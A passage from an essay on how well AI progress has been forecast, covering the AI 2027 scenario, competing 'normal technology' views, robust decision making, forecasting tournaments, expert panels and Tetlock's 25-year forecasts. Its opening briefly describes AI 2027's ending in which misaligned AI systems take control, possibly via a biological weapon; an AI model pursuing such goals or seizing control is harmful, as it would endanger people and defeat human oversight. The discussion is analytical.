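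The authors seem to have treated the details this way. They had to choose specific goals for their AI systems, and Lifland recalls giving those goals perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. He regards the biological weapon in the race ending as one possible mechanism among many. He thinks that once systems with the wrong goals run everything, people will lose control somehow. The probability of the ending is then the sum over all the routes to it, so it is higher than the probability of the one route described. This is a sound answer to the ten-step calculation, but it relies on the general argument that such systems would be dangerous, and the story adds no evidence for that argument.

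Writing a scenario can also expose a flaw in its author's thinking. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to write a happier ending for *AI 2027*, in which the world slowed AI development for long enough to be confident that AI was safe, rather than for only a few months. They abandoned it because every version needed political decisions they found unrealistic. Kokotajlo has also found that a future he had dismissed looked more plausible once he had written out the steps. He says he would never have asked how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings if he had not had to write the chapter on 2026.

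Failing to imagine a plausible route is weak evidence that none exists. But a written route lets critics identify the exact step they reject, which they can't do with a phrase like "fast takeoff".

### A slower future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a competing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to turn a new method into products and reorganise their work around them. Safety requirements slow this further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. They doubt that AI will gain overwhelming power from intelligence alone, since much knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world.

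Some of their claims are definite enough to check. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect impressive test results to translate slowly into useful work. Other critics of *AI 2027* have made checkable predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027, although people could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

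So far the economic evidence fits both pictures. Todd reports no large effects of AI on GDP or employment by October 2026, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but *AI 2027* also describes fairly ordinary economic conditions until AI automates research in 2027. Revenue has grown unusually fast, which suggests that adoption is quicker than a comparison with electricity would imply. Each side can cite the revenue figures, which the blog Second Thoughts calls very high for such a new technology but very low for systems with such good test scores.

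The blog also argued that the two views lead to similar predictions until AI reaches a strong form of AGI. In the comments, Lifland objected that useful evidence should appear earlier if people look for it carefully. The most obvious evidence would be the speed of research inside AI companies. If AI took over most coding but research barely sped up, this would count against *AI 2027* well before anyone could measure an effect on GDP. A large speedup would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI research, but not necessarily against their expectation that hospitals and factories will change slowly.

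Another commenter objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of steady progress up to early 2027 and one of a sudden leap. Successful predictions about the steady progress are weak evidence for the leap. Kokotajlo's record from 2021 is also weak evidence for the leap, and he says it should raise confidence in *AI 2027* only to a limited extent. He points out that the newer scenario extends fewer years ahead but includes more technological transitions.

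### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners can act without deciding which scenario is right. RAND researchers developed a method called robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan and use a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, rather than predicting one future and choosing the best plan for it. They look for what the futures where the plan fails have in common, change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

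In one application, the researchers tested the long-term plan of a water agency in Southern California. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined, supplies from elsewhere shrank, and less rain soaked into the ground. The researchers then tried versions of the plan that saved more water early and added new supplies only if monitoring showed a shortage. They could do this without anyone first agreeing on how likely a dry future was.

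To apply this to AI, suppose a government is considering an oversight agency for advanced AI. The agency would cost $4 billion a year and take two years to become effective. If AGI arrives before the agency is effective, the damage is $100 billion. The government could open the agency at the start of 2027, or it could trust a median forecast of 2035 for AGI and open it at the start of 2033. The table gives each policy's total cost, in billions of dollars, up to and including the year AGI arrives. All the numbers are invented.

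| Policy | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open in 2027 | 12 | 36 | 76 |
| Open in 2033 | 100 | 12 | 52 |
| Monitor, and open two years before AGI | 13.5 | 16.5 | 21.5 |

In the first two rows, waiting until 2033 is $24 billion cheaper than opening early if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, and $88 billion more expensive if it arrives in 2029. Opening early is worthwhile if the chance of arrival in 2029 is above 24/(24 + 88), or 21%. Forecasters disagree about this kind of probability, and more debate may not settle it. The planners would also have to agree on the damage, because the threshold would rise to 39% if the damage were only $50 billion.

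An analyst using robust decision making would look for the conditions under which the later opening fails, in this case an early arrival of AGI, and then for a cheap way to fix the plan. The third row adds a monitoring team, at $0.5 billion a year, and the agency opens when the team sees a warning sign. If the sign always comes two years before AGI, this plan costs at most $4.5 billion more than the best of the three plans in any of these futures, and no one needs to know in 2027 when AGI will arrive.

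If AGI arrives in 2029 and the sign comes only one year ahead, the agency isn't ready under the revised plan, and the total cost is $109.5 billion, more than under either original policy. Passing the law and hiring key staff beforehand could shorten the preparation time. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which coding automation leads to superintelligence within a year, is a useful test of such a plan even for people who consider it improbable.

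The method covers only the futures that someone thought to include. It also needs a model of how each policy changes the outcome. Water engineers have good models of reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how an oversight agency would affect AI companies.

### RAND's advice on AGI

In an April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts in much the same way. They advise governments to prepare for an early arrival of AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They argue that plans for difficult futures often prove useful in easier ones. But governments can't prepare fully for every plausible disaster, so they have to judge which ones are more likely when they divide a limited budget, whether or not they write down probabilities.

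Sarma and colleagues want different policies to depend on different evidence. They would base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, such as whether the systems help attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity. In their view, help for workers can wait until changes in jobs and productivity are observed, while investment in innovation should continue regardless of when transformative AI is expected. They also want forecasters to give conditional estimates. An official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance can't judge whether a new law would raise or lower that chance without separate forecasts for what happens with and without the law.

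Language models wrote drafts for the review, and its human authors found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers in them. They say each of them then checked every reference, but the review's figures are still worth checking against their sources.

The review says planners should abandon the assumptions behind late arrival dates if, for example, AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. These triggers are better than a vague promise to "monitor developments", but they are hard to observe. METR's main set of tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which is far short of several weeks. Governments depend on AI companies to learn how much research AI has automated. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies track this in a standard format, but expect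 them to hesitate to share the results for fear of competitors and regulators.

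## Superforecasters, AI experts and the public compared on AI questions

A government preparing for both early and late AGI still has to decide whose probabilities to use when dividing a limited budget. Survey respondents, modellers and scenario writers have mostly forecast different things, so their records are hard to compare. Tournaments and standing panels avoid this problem by asking several groups the same questions at about the same time.

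### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts who worked professionally on one of these subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated in separate groups. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision.

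Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers instead offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

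Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because long-range forecasts were unlikely to embarrass them. They report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described more ordinary problems with the discussion. One often waited over a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of the question. Another doubted that written comment threads could settle anything so complex. If these participants are right, better-organised discussion might have brought the groups closer together.

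The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), and a commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox conclusions.

Comparisons with the public are even harder for rare events. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. They gave far lower estimates after seeing examples of low probabilities. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants but could not cite a test of this.

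### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the middle of a ranking to its bottom 3%.

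Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat assuming no change, but no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

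Experts and superforecasters were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than a straight-line extension of the existing trend. Recruiting them is easiest to justify for questions where there is no trend to extend or the trend may be about to break.

AI was one of the subjects where assuming no change would have been badly wrong. For four AI questions, the table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

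| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

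Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI, which suggests that they were not simply cautious about technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

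The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in all six cases. This helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore come from a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot from their own field, which helped on AI because that field happened to move fastest.

### How much four AI outcomes prove

The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. We can infer more about the two groups from this if the outcomes count as four pieces of evidence rather than one.

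If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the separate chances. For the superforecasters that is 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 3 in 100,000. For the experts it is about 2 in 1,000, 65 times as high.

However, AI systems that improve at one test usually improve at others, so the outcomes were probably not independent. In the extreme case, AI always reaches the other three scores if it wins Olympiad gold. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, and the experts' figure is only about four times the superforecasters'. An intermediate assumption is that the three benchmark scores rise together but are independent of the Olympiad result.

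| Assumption | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes independent | 0.003% | 0.2% | 65 |
| Three benchmarks rise together, Olympiad separate | 0.17% | 1.8% | 11 |
| All four rise together | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4 |

A reader who began with equal trust in both groups' forecasts of AI benchmarks should now favour the experts by between 4 to 1 and 65 to 1. The lower part of this range is more plausible because all four results depended on the same advances in language models. A ratio of 4 to 1 is useful evidence, but it would not settle a disagreement between people whose initial trust in the two groups differed widely.

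A high ratio wouldn't mean the experts were good forecasters either. If the outcomes were independent, a third group that had given each one a 60% chance would beat the experts by a factor of 65, the same factor by which the experts beat the superforecasters.

AI experts and superforecasters also expected too little progress in an earlier contest. Sarma and colleagues describe how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Both the contest and the 2022 tournament included the MATH benchmark, so their results partly reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress. Most Metaculus forecasters are not AI researchers, so their result suggests that outsiders can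 keep up with a technical field if they follow it closely.

### Near-term accuracy and views of 2100

The organisers compared participants' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions with their views on the risks by 2100, hoping to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards either high or low risk.

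Near-term skill may still matter for long-range questions. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the participants' skill may have varied too little for a link to show up. But given this result, nobody can dismiss the experts' fears about 2100 on the grounds that superforecasters are better forecasters, or accept those fears because experts did better on four AI questions.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their opinions most.

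The next batch of outcomes from the 2022 tournament is also due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1. Failure to reach AGI by 2030 would therefore be very weak evidence of which group had judged AI better.

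### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 forecasts predate ChatGPT, and many participants have surely changed their minds since. To track such changes, the institute set up a three-year panel on AI alone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of superforecasters, members of the public and experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

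The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that when its expert panel launched, the median expert expected much more AI progress than the public did and much less than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. Computer scientists' forecasts did not differ systematically from those of economists.

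The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The table gives median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first two questions use METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
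| Year the time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

AI nearly overtook the first forecast while people were still answering the survey. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the medians of the other two groups.

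The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, as in METR's original trend, since growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been more than six hours.

Their answers for later years imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, and the median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, which is roughly one doubling every three years. Even the old seven-month trend would reach 8 hours by the autumn of 2027. Many people probably answered the two questions without checking one against the other, though the experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

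Something similar may have happened with the larger questions. Panellists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that runs from everyday inventions up to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the two highest levels, which start at technologies as important as agriculture, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. Those levels are close to the usual definition of transformative AI. Yet the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, which together imply only a 20% chance by 2039. The AGI question is demanding because the system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. A system could fall short of this and still transform society, but the 15-point difference also depends on comparing an average with a median.

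The AGI question is also odd because it will count as answered when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists, so a panellist has to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its launch post after titotal pointed out an error in how it had presented one. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* approved of the correction.

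Superforecasters now give earlier dates than experts for AGI and for the eight-hour time horizon. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters also raised their average rating more, by 0.39 of a level compared with 0.20 for the experts. Superforecasters remain more cautious on other questions. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a separate survey in which they tended to expect slower AI progress by 2030 than AI specialists or the public did. Superforecasters' low forecasts in 2022 may have reflected how little many of them knew about AI at the time, which would be easier to correct than a fault in how they forecast.

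### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd sits on the panel and has compared its forecasts with what happened over 18 months. In his October 2026 article, he ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate and AI experts as somewhat better, though all three groups expected less than happened. He ranks *AI 2027* near the top for accuracy. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

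| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
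| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist was even further off. Of his five formal forecasts, he counts three as within the range he gave and two as far too slow. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

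He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that benchmark scores follow an S-curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

Todd is not a neutral judge of these forecasts, because he writes a newsletter about AGI and had already argued that it could arrive by 2030. He also chose which questions to discuss, and several concern benchmarks on which AI did unusually well. Progress was rapid over the eighteen months, which favours anyone who expected rapid progress, whatever their reasons.

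His rule for company leaders is less reassuring when applied to long-range forecasts. If something promised in six months arrives in 18, it is only a year late, but it has taken three times as long as promised. At the same ratio, something forecast to take ten years would take thirty.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a check on Todd's ranking from a larger group of 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Todd, who was bolder than most of the expert panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

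On four other benchmarks, this group was almost exactly right once, too low twice and too high once. Its largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where it forecast 62% and the best score reached 82%. The group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. It gave median chances of 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases that all happened. Its Brier score was 0.26, no better than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% each time.

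These newsletter readers lacked the superforecasters' records and, in most cases, the experts' seniority. Their success on benchmark questions suggests that following the latest results closely matters more for near-term AI forecasts than either qualification. Readers who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, which agrees with the tournament's finding that near-term accuracy is only weakly related to views of the distant future.

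### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd concentrates on people who expected too little, and a fair comparison also has to count the forecasts that went too far. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 bold public predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. One came true, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The other four failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
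- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk, on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The list is short, the website doesn't name its grader, and people could argue about whether agents have "joined the workforce". It still shows that the choice of questions can determine which forecaster scores better. A sceptic who gave all five predictions a 5% chance would have a Brier score of 0.18, and a believer who gave them 90% would have 0.65. If they gave the same probabilities to the tournament's four AI outcomes, the sceptic would score 0.90 and the believer 0.01.

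Larger sets of questions show a more regular pattern. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of measures based on research publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. The analysis's author warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

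The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis also overestimated some outcomes. They expected AI to score 88% on a test of fixing software bugs, but the actual score was 80.9%. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the real figure. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. However, many of them assumed revenue would at most triple in a year, which would have given $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

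Revenue therefore doesn't fit the simple story that AI gets more capable but nobody finds a use for it, though the wider economic effects fit it better. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life are. Todd says he and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

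Whether this counts against the bold forecasters depends on the dates they gave. The years Altman and Hinton named have passed. In *AI 2027* the economy changes little before 2027, so little economic change in 2026 doesn't count against it.

Most experts have made much more modest economic forecasts. In the survey that Klement summarises, all groups expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even if progress were rapid, only AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year. These forecasts run to around 2030, and comparing them with actual growth will test whether caution about the economy was justified, much as the tournament tested caution about benchmarks.

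A similar disagreement exists about capabilities. Naam's data on research work at OpenAI and Google are evidence against forecasts that AI will do tasks worth years of human work by 2027. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says the same forecasters have been "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

### One shared error or the wrong method

Starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works well for elections and wars, but it seems to have failed repeatedly in AI. A 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human forecasters, and the AI systems that now match them on ordinary questions, gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes.

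Some of the specialists interviewed for the post see no special problem in the long list of failed forecasts. Even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong about one in twenty of the events they call 95% certain. AI capabilities rise and fall together, so a forecaster who underestimated the general pace between 2022 and 2026 would have been wrong about dozens of benchmarks at once. These specialists therefore treat the failures as a single error, and they expect errors to even out later.

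Others think that reasoning from one big idea, which usually produces poor forecasts, may work better for AI. The successful AI forecasters started from scaling, the idea that AI systems become more capable in a regular way as developers use more computing power and data, rather than from base rates. Luu blamed this habit of reasoning from a big idea for the futurists' poor record, but in AI it would have produced better forecasts than caution did.

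The pattern of misses is hard to explain as a single piece of bad luck, because forecasters made new forecasts after seeing the earlier surprises. Suppose that on three occasions, each time knowing how the previous forecast had turned out, they gave a 20% chance to progress at least as fast as what followed. If those probabilities were right, the chance of being surprised all three times would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, however closely the benchmarks move together within each period. The real forecasts overlap in time, so they provide fewer than three independent tests, but more than one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that benchmark results at the end of 2025 were again ahead of most panellists' near-term expectations, although everyone had had three years to absorb the arrival of ChatGPT.

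Bad luck also wouldn't imply that AI progress must now slow down. If past forecasts were sound but unlucky, future ones should be too high about as often as they are too low. Predicting a slowdown requires separate evidence, such as a shortage of money or data. METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite, although Mother Jones notes that it relies on scores from well-specified tests, the kind of measure that forecasters have consistently underestimated.

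Reasoning from scaling also has a mixed record. Cotra built her 2020 model on it, but Astral Codex Ten wrote that her median date of about 2050 "no longer seems plausible". She knew from the mechanism what to measure, but she also needed the right growth rates. *AI 2027* used a similar approach and assumed rates that were too fast for 2025.

Much of the recent error arose because the panel and Todd gave too much weight to data from before 2024, which is a simpler explanation than either side of the dispute offers. Extending the trend of the last two years would have produced closer forecasts without any theory of why AI improves. Such a theory matters more for forecasts ten or twenty years ahead, which depend mostly on whether that trend continues.

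Forecasters can't fix the problem just by assuming faster progress. The specialists at the institute considered telling an AI forecasting system to adopt the views of people who expect AGI soon, but they said the system merely raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow. A human panel that added a fixed correction for past surprises would do much the same, and its forecasts of economic growth and employment would get worse, because cautious forecasts on those subjects have been right so far.

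## How accuracy falls with distance, and tests that do not wait decades

Tournaments and panels have only scored AI forecasts that looked about three years ahead. Tetlock, whose research Muehlhauser thought came closest to his standards, asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts that mostly looked 5 to 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year dates passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis, and the paper thanks Muehlhauser for his prodding.

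### What "Expert Political Judgment" found

These forecasts were a sideline of the project behind Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock and colleagues say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the book's experts did, and cite a 2012 *New York Times* article, "Political scientists are lousy forecasters", and a 2016 article by the British politician Michael Gove. In the popular account of the book, experts predict politics no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

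The book mainly covered forecasts one, three and five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and also struggled to beat base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Those are poor results for professionals, but the book did not find that experts were no better than chance. Everyone's accuracy fell with distance, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. The book had almost no data on forecasts beyond five years, so it can't support the claim that long-range forecasting is futile.

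### Forecasts 25 years ahead

In 1988 Tetlock questioned 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997 he questioned 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in secession and border disputes (a person could be both). The 1997 specialists were supposed to have written articles or other analyses on their subject. The others were highly educated generalists, a stronger comparison group than the general public.

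Participants estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border between two countries would move. They chose probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of 10% and spent only about a minute on each country. About 65% of all answers were zero, partly because participants were told to round anything below 5% down to zero.

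India and Pakistan became declared nuclear powers in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, including Sudan and Russia–Ukraine.

Tetlock and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simple rules. The "no change" rule gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every event the frequency with which such events later happened. Nobody could have known that frequency in 1988 or 1997, so this rule is harder to beat than a base rate estimated from the information available at the time. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

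| Subject and distance | Events that happened | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear, average | 8% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
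| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Borders, average | 15% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

Specialists clearly did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. On borders they did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance. Nuclear specialists also raised fewer false alarms, which is evidence against the suspicion that they see danger everywhere because their careers depend on it. When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

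Error grew by about 0.002 a year on nuclear questions and 0.005 a year on borders. That is 2.5 times as fast, though the ratio is rough because both figures have only one significant digit. Some of the growth is unavoidable, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, which makes outcomes harder to predict. Comparing the forecasters with the base-rate rule allows for this. Nuclear specialists had about a third of the rule's error at ten years and half of it at 25. On borders, both groups had about two-thirds of the rule's error at ten years and nearly nine-tenths at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage.

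Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests that much of the disagreement at that distance was random. Some evidence from shorter ranges also suggests that skilled forecasters can look further ahead without being less reliable. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away about as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away.

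The nuclear result is less certain than it looks from the statistics, because the main test treats 126 combinations of country and forecast distance as separate observations. Ten of these count as events that happened, but all ten come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan tested its bombs in response to India's tests. The ten therefore amount to roughly two independent events, one in South Asia and one in North Korea. A group that happened to worry about those two places would have done well whatever its general skill.

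Some evidence suggests that the specialists had good reasons. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea's first test came nine years later. This example was chosen after the outcome was known, but the paper says the pattern of forecasts suggests that such reasoning was common among the specialists. The paper also reports that the specialists' advantage grew slightly when the scores were recalculated as if Iran had acquired the bomb.

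Tetlock and colleagues suggest that knowledge helped more with nuclear weapons because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of borders. They consider rushed conditions a weaker explanation, since both groups of specialists were rushed.

### How small risks add up

A long-range forecaster also has to judge how a yearly risk accumulates. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

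1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of happening at least once in a century. Some people mistakenly add the yearly chances and get 100%, or average them and get 1%.

In the 1997 survey, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The specialists' average answers were 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%. A constant risk of about half a percent a year would give similar figures of 5%, 12%, 23% and 40%. The non-specialists gave 13% for ten years and 42% for a hundred. If their ten-year figure applied to every decade, the risk over a century would be 75%. They therefore either expected the danger to decline or did not adjust enough for the longer period.

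People made a similar adjustment on the other questions. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in five years should give it 41% in 25 years if the risk stays constant. Most participants who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than a constant risk implies, though nuclear specialists came closest. Tetlock and colleagues think this is most likely because people stayed too close to their first answer.

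A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk should give a lower long-run probability than the compound formula does. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 2% a year. Your probability for the first year is 1%, which would compound to 63% over a century, but your probability for the century should be half of 87%, or about 43%. The two differ because each year without the event makes it more likely that the risk was zero all along. Davidson's model of AGI arrival works the same way, in that each year without AGI lowers its estimate for the next year. Forecasts of transformative AI that grow more slowly than the compound formula therefore aren't necessarily mistaken.

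### Why slow variables are a poor stand-in for AI

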